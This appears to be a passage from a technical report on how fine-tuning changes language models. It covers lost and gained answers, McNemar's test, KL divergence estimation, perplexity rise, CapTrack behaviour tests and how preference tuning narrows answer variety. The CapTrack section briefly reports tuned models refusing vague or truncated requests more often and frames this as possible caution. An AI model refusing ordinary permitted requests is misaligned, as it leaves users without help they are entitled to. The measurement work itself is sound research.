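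Larger models usually lost less. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, the loss was 8.5% with 3 billion parameters and 6.7% with 32 billion. For the s1.1 models, which were trained on a small set of reasoning examples, it was 7.7% with 7 billion and 3.9% with 32 billion. Larger models generally gained less too, perhaps because they start with fewer wrong answers to correct.

Some answers were lost because the model didn't follow the requested format. The benchmarks asked for the letter of an option, but models trained on code sometimes gave a number when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4%, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. The coding models also seemed to forget much more when Harmon and colleagues gave them a chat-style prompt without worked examples. A count of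 lost answers is therefore as sensitive to prompts and marking rules as an average. But a record of individual answers lets a researcher read the lost ones and find out what went wrong.

Harmon and colleagues also tried to undo the losses by merging, which averages the weights of the starting and tuned models. Lin and colleagues had found this to be the best remedy after preference tuning, but it worked less well here. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, mixing in even a small share of the starting model's weights made the tuned model worse. Mixtures with OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Mixtures with OpenThinker, an earlier model in the same series, improved slightly overall but still lost a moderate number of answers.

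Harmon and colleagues offer two possible explanations. They merged only two sets of weights, while earlier work often merged eight or more, and their models' weights may have moved unusually far apart. The number of models can't explain why their results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who also averaged two. The distance between the weights is a possible but unconfirmed explanation. Merging seems worth trying after light preference tuning, but it may not work after heavy training on reasoning or code.

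### McNemar's test

A record of flips also resolves the example of the 1,000 four-choice questions, where a model went from 800 right answers to 770. The totals alone showed neither that the model had got worse nor that its accuracy had stayed within 5 points of the original. Suppose the record shows that the model lost 70 right answers and gained 40.

The suitable test comes from McNemar (1947). In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to detect damage in language models. They studied models compressed or otherwise optimized to run faster and more cheaply, not fine-tuned models. But the test requires only that two models answer the same questions, so it also works for a starting model and its tuned version.

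In the example, 890 questions have the same result before and after tuning. They add equally to both scores and so contribute nothing to the difference. All the evidence about whether the model got worse is in the 110 flips. If tuning had made it neither better nor worse overall, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least 70 losses in 110 such tosses. In general,

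p = Σⱼ C(L + G, j) / 2^(L + G), with j running from L to L + G

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. Here p is about 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation. The test is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, and one-sided because it looks only for a loss.

The flips also give a better interval for the size of the drop. The standard error for paired answers is

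SE = √( [ (L + G)/N − ((L − G)/N)² ] / N )

which comes to 1.04 points, compared with 1.84 when the two scores were treated as separate samples. The 90% interval for the change runs from about −4.7 to −1.3 points. It lies wholly below zero, so the loss is real. It also lies wholly within 5 points, so the equivalence test succeeds as well. After the correction for guessing, the model lost 5.5% of the answers and gained 2.5%.

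Other combinations of losses and gains produce the same 3-point drop but support different conclusions:

| Lost | Gained | p | 90% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | about 1 in a billion | −3.9 to −2.1 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.003 | −4.7 to −1.3 |
| 130 | 100 | 0.03 | −5.5 to −0.5 |

With 230 flips, the loss is still statistically significant, but the data no longer rule out a loss of 5 points or more, because more flips make the estimate of a given drop noisier.

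Kübler and colleagues show that discarding the unchanged questions does not reduce the power to detect a decline. In the example with 110 flips, the net loss of 30 correct answers is 3% of all 1,000 questions but 27% of the 110 that flipped. Discarding the rest makes the effect about nine times larger and the sample about nine times smaller, and the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A researcher still needs the total number of questions to calculate how many points the score fell.

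One study tested compressed versions of several models on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. A version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that stored its weights with 4 bits per number instead of 16 lost 1.73 points. Another version kept the original weights but used 8-bit numbers in the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones. It lost 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Treating the scores as unpaired would have made that drop much harder to detect.

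Kübler and colleagues also say that their tests can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points, but the evidence in that example, from a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, is weaker. Pooling the flips from all benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.025. They flag a model if any one of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05: the pooled test, a test of the worst single benchmark, and a test that combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. In theory, this rule could give a false alarm in up to 15% of cases, although the rate was lower in their simulations. Under that rule, a p-value of 0.025 is some evidence of a loss, but one would want to see the result replicated.

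### Flips when nothing has changed

McNemar's test uses individual answers, but it still tests for a change in the average. If a model lost 130 answers and gained 130, the test would show no decline, while Harmon and colleagues would count 130 losses. To support their view, a researcher needs to know how many of those losses the training caused.

A dispute over compressed models shows the difficulty. According to Kübler and colleagues, *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) found that many individual answers, often 5% or more, had changed in models whose accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original. The paper concluded that accuracy is a poor way to detect damage and proposed counting the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right instead.

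Kübler and colleagues reply that answers also flip when the model is unchanged. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same command on the same machines, always taking the most probable token, and 1.3% of the results flipped. With different software, a different type of processor, or one processor instead of eight, the rate was between 2.4% and 2.8%. These flips occur because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. That order can vary with the hardware or with the other requests in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

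Their comparison of two 8-bit versions of the same model is a good argument against a fixed limit on flips. One version flipped 9.0% of the results and lost 0.79 points, while the other flipped 8.7% and lost nothing measurable. A 5% limit would reject both.

The second model's flips are still meaningful. Its 8.7% flip rate is more than six times the rate for an identical rerun. Since its score is nearly unchanged, it must have lost about 4.3% of the answers and gained as many, whereas the rerun lost about 0.6%. Repeated runs of the starting model show how many answers an unchanged model loses under the same conditions, and a researcher can compare the tuned model's losses with that number. Kübler and colleagues say there is no principled way to state a null hypothesis about flips, but that seems too strong when the researcher can rerun the starting model.

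A better objection to reading every flip as a lost fact is that the original model's own answers vary between runs. Kübler and colleagues ran the uncompressed model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style test with 12,032 questions, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. For 5,604 questions, the result was the same every time, and they proposed dropping these to save computing time. The 4-bit model produced 2,472 flips on the full test, and 2,116 of them were on the remaining questions. So about 86% of the flips were on questions that the original model answered inconsistently, and many of the "lost" answers were ones it had given only some of the time.

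Random sampling of answers makes this problem larger. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q, the chance that it is right in one run and wrong in the next is

q · (1 − q)

For q = 0.95 this is about 5%, and for q = 0.70 it is 21%, even though the model hasn't changed. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero there is no randomness. Their correction for guessing wasn't designed to remove these flips, and their comparisons don't include a starting model tested against itself.

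It is hard to judge how much sampling noise affected Harmon and colleagues' results. Kübler and colleagues got about 20% flips per run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of only 0.3, although on a harder test. Harmon and colleagues' results for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, suggest a much smaller effect for strong models. They suspect that reinforcement learning barely changed this model, and after the correction it lost 1.3% of the answers and gained 1.4%. Sampling noise may therefore explain a good part of the 7% or 8% losses in the smaller models, and some of the apparent advantage of larger models, which tend to answer more consistently. It can't easily explain a model that loses 28.8% and gains 4.2%, because noise alone produces about as many gains as losses.

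Cho and colleagues avoided sampling on their multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the options. Rounding can still flip a close call, but the model's random choice of words can't. This isn't possible when a model has to write out its reasoning. In that case, the researcher can run the starting model several times and give most weight to losses on questions that it answered correctly in every run. (Whether a model could still produce such an answer with a different prompt is a separate question.)

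In the 1,000-question example, suppose a second run of the starting model lost 35 answers and gained 35. Noise alone could then explain about half of the tuned model's 70 losses, and it would be wrong to claim that tuning had erased 70 facts. The net loss of 30 answers would still be valid, because noise adds flips equally in both directions and McNemar's test already allows for them.

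## Drift measured between output distributions

A record of lost and gained answers misses even large shifts in probability if the model's answer stays the same. For example, the probability of the right option can fall from 0.70 to 0.40 while it remains the most likely option. Comparing the two models' probabilities directly shows this shift.

Comparing output distributions doesn't require an answer key, because it measures only how far the models differ. A researcher can use a request for a wedding speech as easily as an algebra problem. The comparison is also less sensitive to rounding errors, which flip some of an unchanged model's answers but barely alter its probabilities. On the same text, the measured distance between an unchanged model and itself is therefore almost zero.

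The weakness is that a distance can't separate good drift from bad: a friendlier writing style and a forgotten language both move the distribution.

### KL divergence in its two directions

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also serves as the penalty in RLHF. Write P₀(v) for the probability that the starting model gives to a next token v, and P(v) for the tuned model's. Then

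D(P ‖ P₀) = Σᵥ P(v) · log [ P(v) / P₀(v) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P ‖ P₀) is the average log ratio of the tuned model's probabilities, P, to the original model's, P₀, weighted by P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence in the other direction, D(P₀ ‖ P), is usually a different number.

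Suppose a film review begins "The film was" and only three tokens can follow. Tuning towards positive reviews changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Next token | Starting model | Tuned model | P · log(P/P₀) | P₀ · log(P₀/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.376 | −0.235 |
| long | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.104 | 0.208 |
| dull | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.069 | 0.277 |
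| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.250 |

The divergence is 0.203 nats from the tuned model to the starting model and 0.250 nats from the starting model to the tuned model. "Good" is the most probable token in both models, so greedy decoding produces the same word before and after fine-tuning.

The two directions are sensitive to different changes. Suppose tuning lowers "dull" to 0.0001, while "good" stays at 0.80 and "long" takes the remaining 0.1999. The divergence from tuned to starting rises only to 0.29 nats, because the tuned model hardly ever writes "dull", so that token gets almost no weight in the average. The divergence from starting to tuned rises to 1.41 nats, because the starting model wrote "dull" a fifth of the time. As the probability of "dull" approached zero, the first figure would level off just below 0.3, while the second would grow without limit.

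D(P ‖ P₀) mainly measures behavior that the tuned model shows but the starting model rarely did, while D(P₀ ‖ P) mainly measures behavior that the starting model showed but the tuned model has stopped showing. The second direction is therefore better for studying forgetting. The RLHF penalty uses the first. Anyone comparing KL figures from two papers has to check which direction each one used.

### From one token to a whole answer

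Since log probabilities add up over the tokens of an answer, the log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. To get the divergence, average this sum over the answers that the tuned model writes. At each position, one can average first over the next token, holding the text so far fixed, and then over the different texts that the tuned model might have written up to that point. The first average is the token divergence at that prefix. For answers to a prompt x, this gives

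D(P ‖ P₀) = Σₜ average of D( P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P₀(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where the average runs over prefixes from the tuned model. The divergence of a whole answer is thus the sum of its expected token divergences.

Suppose the film review continues for one more token, and the two models' next-token distributions differ by 0.01 nats after "good", 0.10 after "long" and 0.50 after "dull". The tuned model writes these words with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the second token adds 0.008 + 0.015 + 0.025 = 0.048 nats, which brings the divergence for the two-token answer to 0.251 nats. The 0.50 nats after "dull" adds only 0.025 because the tuned model writes "dull" just 5% of the time.

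Longer answers usually have a larger total divergence. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Some papers report the total for the whole answer and others report the mean per token, and the two can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same pair of models.

### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can compute the divergence of a whole answer by going through every possible answer, because there are infinitely many. Researchers estimate it from samples instead. The tuned model writes M answers to a prompt, both models compute the probability of each answer, and the researcher averages the log ratios:

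D(P ‖ P₀) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ log [ P(yₘ | x) / P₀(yₘ | x) ]

Papers usually report the result after averaging again over a set of prompts. To measure drift in the other direction, researchers sample answers from the starting model and invert the ratio.

This estimate is right on average but noisy. In the one-token example, a sample of "good" gives 0.47, "long" gives −0.69 and "dull" gives −1.39. One draw in five gives a negative number, although the true divergence can't be negative. The standard deviation of a single draw is 0.55, more than twice the divergence, and it would take about 760 draws to bring the standard error down to 0.02.

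Part of this noise is avoidable. To find the probability of the token it wrote, a model has to compute the probability of every other token too, but the simple estimate ignores those other probabilities. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents an estimator that uses them. At each position in a sampled answer, it computes the exact divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions, then adds the results over the answer. In the one-token example, it gives 0.203 from a single sample. In a longer answer, the only remaining randomness comes from the prefixes that the tuned model writes.

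This step is called Rao–Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its average, given everything already known. Amini and colleagues prove that the new estimate is also right on average, that its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate, and that it is never negative. It adds little computing time because the models have already done most of the computation. It requires the full distributions from both models, so it can't be used with services that return only text.

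They tested the new estimator on GPT-2, a small, old model that had already been trained to write film reviews. They tuned it with DPO towards positive reviews, took the first few tokens of 512 real reviews as prompts, and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. Every sound estimator gave a divergence of 6.76 nats from the tuned model to the starting model. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimator and 0.11 for the new one. With ten samples, it was 0.05 and 0.03. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, the one-sample figures mean that the new estimator roughly halved the variance, about as much as doubling the number of samples would have done. This is a useful saving, but it isn't enough to make a very noisy measurement precise.

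An alternative estimator proposed by Schulman (2020) did much worse in the same test. It adds P₀(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log ratio, which makes every term non-negative and in theory leaves the average unchanged. With one sample per prompt, it gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The poor result came from rare samples in which the tuned model still wrote a negative review. The starting model assigned such reviews a far higher probability, so the added ratio became enormous. Many RLHF programs use this estimator, so a KL figure in a training log may be less reliable than it looks.

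Amini and colleagues also used their estimator to compute the RLHF penalty during training. They trained 18 models with each estimator at various penalty strengths. Of the models with the best trade-offs between high reward and low divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

### The rank of each token

A simpler measure than the divergence shows where in an answer the tuned model departs from its starting model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned model write an answer by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the starting model the same prompt and preceding text, then found the rank of the tuned model's token in the starting model's probabilities. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

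Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the starting model's most probable token, and 92.2% were among its three most probable. The tokens outside the top three mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot", while words that carried facts usually ranked first. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model had only had supervised fine-tuning, showed similar patterns. The differences also shrank as the answers went on. The researchers took this as evidence that alignment is largely superficial and that the knowledge in the answers comes from pretraining.

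This measure lets anyone read the shifted words and see what kind of change took place. But the percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. In a 100-token answer, 77.7% agreement leaves about 22 places where the starting model would have chosen a different token, and one early change can redirect everything after it. For example, if the tuned model opens with "Sorry" where the starting model would have begun to explain, the starting model may well pick the same words from then on, because it is now continuing a refusal. Part of the agreement late in an answer comes from both models continuing the same text.

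Ranks also don't show changes in probability that leave the order intact. "Good" in the film review ranks first before and after tuning, although its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Because the tuned model writes the text, the measure can't detect a fact that the starting model would have mentioned but the tuned model leaves out. To look for lost knowledge, a researcher could have the starting model write the text and look up its words in the tuned model's ranking.

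The Llama 2 figures are now dated, but researchers still use token-level comparisons. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on reasoning problems, using both SFT and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt. Besides benchmark scores, they examined how output patterns and token probabilities changed with training.

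### Agreement with the starting model's predictions

The next measure treats the starting model's own predictions as if they were the answer key. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used the ordinary training loss for predicting the next token, except that the target was the token predicted by the starting model and not the one in the text. If v* is the starting model's prediction, the loss at that position is

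−log P(v*)

and the measure is the average over a large body of text. This is a cross-entropy, which is the general name for a loss of this kind.

Kalajdzievski gives three reasons for not measuring forgetting against the real next token. The starting model may have predicted the text badly, in which case it had little to forget. Tuning may improve some predictions and worsen others, so the average hides the loss. And the starting model may have given the real token a low probability, which may hardly change even when the model's top predictions change a great deal.

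An experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model illustrates the second reason. Kalajdzievski tuned it on 6,400 instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then tested it on the ARC science questions. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, yet the tuned model gave the same answer as the starting model on just 67.2% of the questions. In some of the other 32.8%, one wrong answer must have replaced another. Because the net drop was 2.1 points, the tuned model can have gone from right to wrong on at most about 17.5% of the questions.

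The starting model isn't certain of its own predictions, so its loss against them is positive even before any tuning. For the film review, where its most likely word had a probability of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. After tuning, the probability of that word is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. The loss has fallen even though the distribution has moved, so a model that becomes more confident in the starting model's most likely words will appear to have a negative amount of forgetting.

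Using the starting model's whole distribution as the target avoids this. The loss then equals D(P₀ ‖ P) plus a constant that depends only on the starting model (1.03 nats in the example), so it rises exactly as much as the divergence does. A researcher who has both full distributions has little reason to prefer the single-token version.

Kalajdzievski measured this loss on a set of Wikipedia articles while tuning the model on instructions or on recent news, using small add-on weights of six different sizes. The loss rose almost linearly as the loss on the tuning data fell, and a straight line explained 94.5% of the variance for the instructions and 97.4% for the news. For each 0.1 drop in the tuning loss, the loss against the starting model rose by about 0.17 for the instructions and 0.11 for the news. The paper calls this quantity forgetting, but this report calls it drift. The result shows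 that the model couldn't learn the new data in these ways without changing its predictions about Wikipedia articles, but it doesn't show how many of those changes were for the worse.

### The rise in perplexity on earlier training examples

A third measure goes back to texts that the model has trained on before. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a model, and its logarithm is the average of −log P per token. For a text of T tokens y₁ … y_T, tuning raises the log perplexity by

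z = (1/T) Σₜ [ log P₀(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

A rise of 0.1 means that the tuned model gives each token of the text about 10% less probability, as a geometric average. If the starting model had written the text, the expected total rise over its tokens would be D(P₀ ‖ P). With real documents, z measures how much worse the model has become at predicting text it once learned from.

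Log perplexity can be measured on each document separately, so researchers can see which documents a model predicts less well after fine-tuning. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo, an open model whose training data are public, separately on each of 85 tasks. They then measured the rise in log perplexity on about 140,000 documents from its pretraining data. The results form a table with one row per task and one column per document.

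The table turned out to have a fairly simple structure. In the simplest case, each task has a strength a, each document has a fragility b, and the rise is their product:

zᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ · bⱼ

Every task would then affect the same documents most, and tasks would differ only in how much damage they did overall. Such a table has rank 1. A rank-1 approximation explained more than half of the variance, and a rank-3 approximation, which adds two more products of the same kind, explained more than 69%. The extra products allow for documents that are affected more by some tasks than by others. For example, posts from the programming site Stack Overflow were affected less when the 7-billion-parameter model learned to summarise and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks.

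Jin and Ren measured the similarity between the task and each document by comparing words, internal representations and gradients (the direction in which training pushes the weights). None of these measures had a correlation above 0.1 with the rise in perplexity. A developer therefore can't tell which documents' perplexity will rise most just from how close their topics are to that of the tuning data.

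But a few measurements are enough for a rough prediction. For a new task, Jin and Ren measured the rise on 30 random documents and estimated it for the rest from the pattern in earlier tasks, much as a film service predicts a customer's ratings from those of other customers. They also predicted which correct answers an instruction-tuned OLMo would lose. Their F1 score, which combines the share of predicted losses that were real with the share of real losses that they predicted, was 58, compared with 6 for random guessing.

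A model that only added a number for the task to a number for the example scored 56. So most of the predictor's success came from overall differences in how fragile examples are and how harmful tasks are, and the finer pattern of which tasks affect which examples added only a little. The best score was 44 on kinds of task that weren't in the predictor's training data. The pattern was also weaker in newer models. A rank-3 approximation explained more than 88% of the variance for the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 65% for OLMo 2, and it may explain even less in more capable models.

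Jin and Ren then mixed old training examples into the tuning data, favoring those they expected the model to forget. In most of their setups, this reduced the rise in perplexity on other old examples significantly more than random selection did. On benchmark tasks, however, the improvement over random selection was not statistically significant.

### How much a score can change

There is nevertheless a mathematical link between drift and scores. Take one prompt and a marking rule that gives every answer y a score s(y) between 0 and 1. If both models sample their answers, the mean score changes by

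Σ [ P(y) − P₀(y) ] · s(y), summed over all answers y

The change is largest when the rule gives 1 to every answer that became more probable and 0 to all the others. It then equals the total probability that moved from some answers to others, which statisticians call the total variation distance. In the film example it is 0.30, the probability that "good" gained. The largest possible fall is the same size.

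Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), with the divergence in either direction. Over many prompts, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average (an instance of Jensen's inequality). So

size of the change in mean score ≤ √( mean D / 2 )

where D is the divergence of the whole answer. A mean of 0.02 nats gives √0.01, or 0.10, so the score can change by up to 10 points out of 100. In the film example the limit is 32 points, and a rule that rewards "good" would produce a change of 30, so the limit can be close to the truth. A rule that rewards "dull" would show a fall of 15.

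A developer could use this inequality to show that tuning preserved an ability, without marking any answers. Guaranteeing a change of at most 5 points requires a mean divergence of at most 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats per answer. Few tuned models will meet that standard on long answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, write the same limit in terms of tokens, as √(H · d / 2), where H is the maximum length of an answer and d is the mean divergence per token. With 500 tokens and 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 158 points, which rules nothing out on a 100-point scale. To guarantee a change of at most 10 points at that length, d would have to be 0.00004 nats. The 6.76 nats in the film-review experiment are also far too large for the inequality to be informative.

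A large divergence doesn't imply a large loss of capability. Suppose a tuned model opens every reply with a greeting that its starting model used 1% of the time. The greeting adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the divergence, but every answer after it may still be correct. A model that settles on one of several equally good phrasings can also diverge without losing capability.

The limit also applies only when the models sample their answers at the probabilities in the formula. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, where a minute change in probability can reverse an answer. If the starting model gives the right option 50.1% and the wrong one 49.9% on every question of a test, and tuning swaps the two figures, the divergence is about 0.000008 nats. Accuracy then falls by 0.2 points under sampling, as the inequality permits, but from 100% to zero under greedy decoding. Real tests don't consist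 entirely of near-ties, but a small KL divergence doesn't by itself guarantee that a greedy benchmark score will hold.

### What a mean hides, and which prompts to use

A mean divergence, like a mean score, can hide a large change on a few prompts. Suppose a tuned model diverges from the starting model by 0.01 nats on 99 prompts and by 10 nats on one. Its mean divergence is about 0.11 nats, the same as that of a second tuned model that diverges by 0.11 nats on all 100 prompts. Yet the first model has hardly changed except on one kind of request, where it now behaves very differently, while the second has shifted a little everywhere.

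Applied to each prompt separately, the inequality limits the change in mean score to 8 points for the first model and 23 for the second. But on its one bad prompt, the first model may have gone from always right to always wrong, which can't have happened to the second model on any prompt. A user who depends on that kind of request would much prefer the second model. It therefore helps to report the median and largest values along with the mean, and to read the answers to the prompts with the largest divergence. Within a long answer, it also helps to check the tokens with the largest divergence, because a single reversed "not" can matter more than hundreds of slight changes in wording.

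A small average divergence on one set of prompts doesn't limit the divergence on another. Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting should be measured on prompts from the earlier task rather than on the tuning prompts, where the RLHF penalty applies, because the loss on the earlier task depends on how the model's behaviour has changed on that task. Drift on the tuning prompts matches drift on the earlier task only when the two sets of prompts are sufficiently similar. They therefore take prompts from the earlier task, generate answers with the earlier version of the model, P₀, and compute D(P₀ ‖ P) at each token.

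They trained models that read images as well as text on five tasks in a row, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts, using GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the current task's prompts. For a model with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy immediately after learning each task was 58.7% with the penalty and 59.3% without it. By the end of the sequence, it had fallen to 52.2% and 48.5%. So the penalty went with less forgetting in this model but by no means prevented it, and Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit across the three sizes they tested. (Whether the distance on earlier prompts predicts forgetting in general is a separate question.)

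Any choice of prompts leaves something out. Kalajdzievski used Wikipedia text to represent a model's general knowledge, which is reasonable for facts about history but not for code or polite conversation. Jin and Ren sampled from the pretraining data, which isn't possible for the many models whose developers keep those data secret. A developer who tunes a model on customer-service chats but wants it to keep translating Welsh has to measure the divergence on Welsh prompts too.

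## Changes that accuracy does not score

A high divergence on Welsh prompts would show that a tuned model now writes Welsh differently, but not whether it has become curt, evasive or repetitive. To find that out, a researcher has to name the behaviour and build a test for it. Such tests are worthwhile because a model can keep its benchmark scores and still become worse to use. For example, it might answer exam questions as well as before, but reply in two sentences where its users want two paragraphs and refuse any request that is slightly vague.

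*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) used SFT to train seven models on a mixture of examples that was half medical. All seven became more accurate at classifying causal claims in biomedical texts, but that score did not show how their answers to patients' questions had changed. A judge model compared answers from before and after tuning, without knowing which was which. The tuned version won fewer than half of the comparisons for every model, and only 9% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and such judges often favour longer answers, so length may explain part of the result.

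### CapTrack's three groups of behaviour

Thede and colleagues use a broad definition of forgetting, which covers any systematic drift that makes a model's abilities, default behaviour or handling of instructions worse. They sort what they measure into three groups:

- CAN is what a model can do with an ideal prompt. It covers knowledge, reasoning, the use of supplied text, and whether these hold up when the wording, topic or language changes.
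- WILL is what a model does by default: whether it answers at all, how much it covers, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
- HOW is how a model carries out instructions. It covers obeying constraints, producing valid structured output, calling software tools, keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation, handling long documents and citing the right source.

The tests use about 14,500 items from 30 benchmarks. When a program can't grade an answer, the judge model decides one narrow point at a time, such as whether the answer contains a particular claim, and a fixed rule adds up the decisions. Results are relative changes from the starting model, not percentage points.

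The seven models were instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues trained them further for law and, separately, for medicine, using SFT on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, or SFT followed by DPO. About half of each mixture was general material, included to protect the models' other abilities.

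The leading example is the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after legal tuning. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and by 0.7% on IFEval, the test of explicit constraints. A developer who checked only those two scores would have missed that its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% and its answers became 4.3% less verbose.

Multilingual robustness is itself an accuracy score, for school maths in ten languages and questions about passages in six. This makes the multilingual result a weaker argument against accuracy than it first appears, because it shows only that two popular benchmarks missed a large loss that a third would have detected. Changes that no answer key covers are better evidence for the WILL group. The table gives some of the changes after legal SFT, averaged over the models in each family.

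| Change after legal SFT, in % | Qwen 3 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points of a reference answer covered | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Verbosity | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Instruction following | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

Llama and Gemma now gave shorter, plainer answers that left out more of what the reference answers contained. Their scores for keeping track of a conversation fell by 16.6% and 10.2%, respectively. Scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly in maths and programming, so both models lost ability as well as changing style. Qwen changed much less, although its multilingual scores fell. Thede and colleagues suspect that differences in earlier training data explain the gap between model families, but the developers don't publish enough to check. Size did not predict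 how much a model drifted, except that smaller models became worse at citing the right source.

DPO changed the models less than SFT did. It reduced verbosity by at most 6.7% and left knowledge largely intact. Applied after SFT, it also repaired some of the damage: Llama's drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of key points ended 4.8% above the starting model's. DPO had costs of its own, however. Multilingual scores fell by about 9% in the affected families, and Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%. (What DPO costs in ability is a larger question.)

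SFT and DPO use different training material, so comparing the methods also partly compares their datasets. Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with general data from Tülu 3 and again found more drift after SFT, so the legal data is unlikely to explain the difference. But SFT trains a model to copy the length and layout of its example answers. If those answers were short and plain, the tuned model's answers would be too, whatever the subject.

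Many of these changes may be harmless or even welcome. Thede and colleagues label any fall of more than 20% "catastrophic", including the falls in Gemma's answer length and emoji use, though a law firm might want both. They acknowledge in their appendix that concise, standard replies suit some fields and that more frequent refusals may reflect caution. Whether a shift is harmful depends on how the model is used, so it can't be determined from the CapTrack scores.

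To test how models handle an incomplete request, they cut the last 100 tokens from long prompts that ended in a question, which removed the question. After legal SFT, Gemma's rate of attempting a response fell by 54.9%, one of the largest figures they report. That would annoy someone who wanted help with the text, but an attempt could also be an invented answer to a question nobody had asked. Counting only attempts and refusals doesn't distinguish such an answer from a sensible request for the missing question.

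### Why preference tuning sharpens a split preference

A benchmark usually takes one answer to each prompt, so it can't show whether a model would give everyone the same answer. Variety matters to someone who wants ten ideas for a story, or who samples many attempts at a hard problem hoping that one succeeds. It also matters when people reasonably disagree and a model's answers reach millions of them. Preference tuning tends to reduce variety, partly because of the formula it optimises.

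Take a prompt with two possible answers, and let p be the share of people who prefer the first. The reward model learns scores whose difference predicts this share:

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), and therefore r₁ − r₂ = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

If 60% prefer the first answer, the difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The RLHF optimum multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), with β the penalty weight, so

P(y₁) / P(y₂) = [ P₀(y₁) / P₀(y₂) ] · [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β)

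If the two answers start out equally likely, the first factor is 1. With β at 0.1, the second is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7. The tuned model then gives the first answer with probability 57.7/58.7, or 98.3%, even though only six people in ten preferred it.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result for both RLHF and DPO, and reports that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the optimal probability of the more popular answer, calculated with the formula for other splits, again with equal starting probabilities.

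| People preferring it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

The model reproduces the split among the raters only at β = 1. The starting model can offset the effect only if it already gives the less popular answer a much higher probability. In the 60% case at β = 0.1, it would have to make that answer 58 times as likely as the other for the two to end up equally likely.

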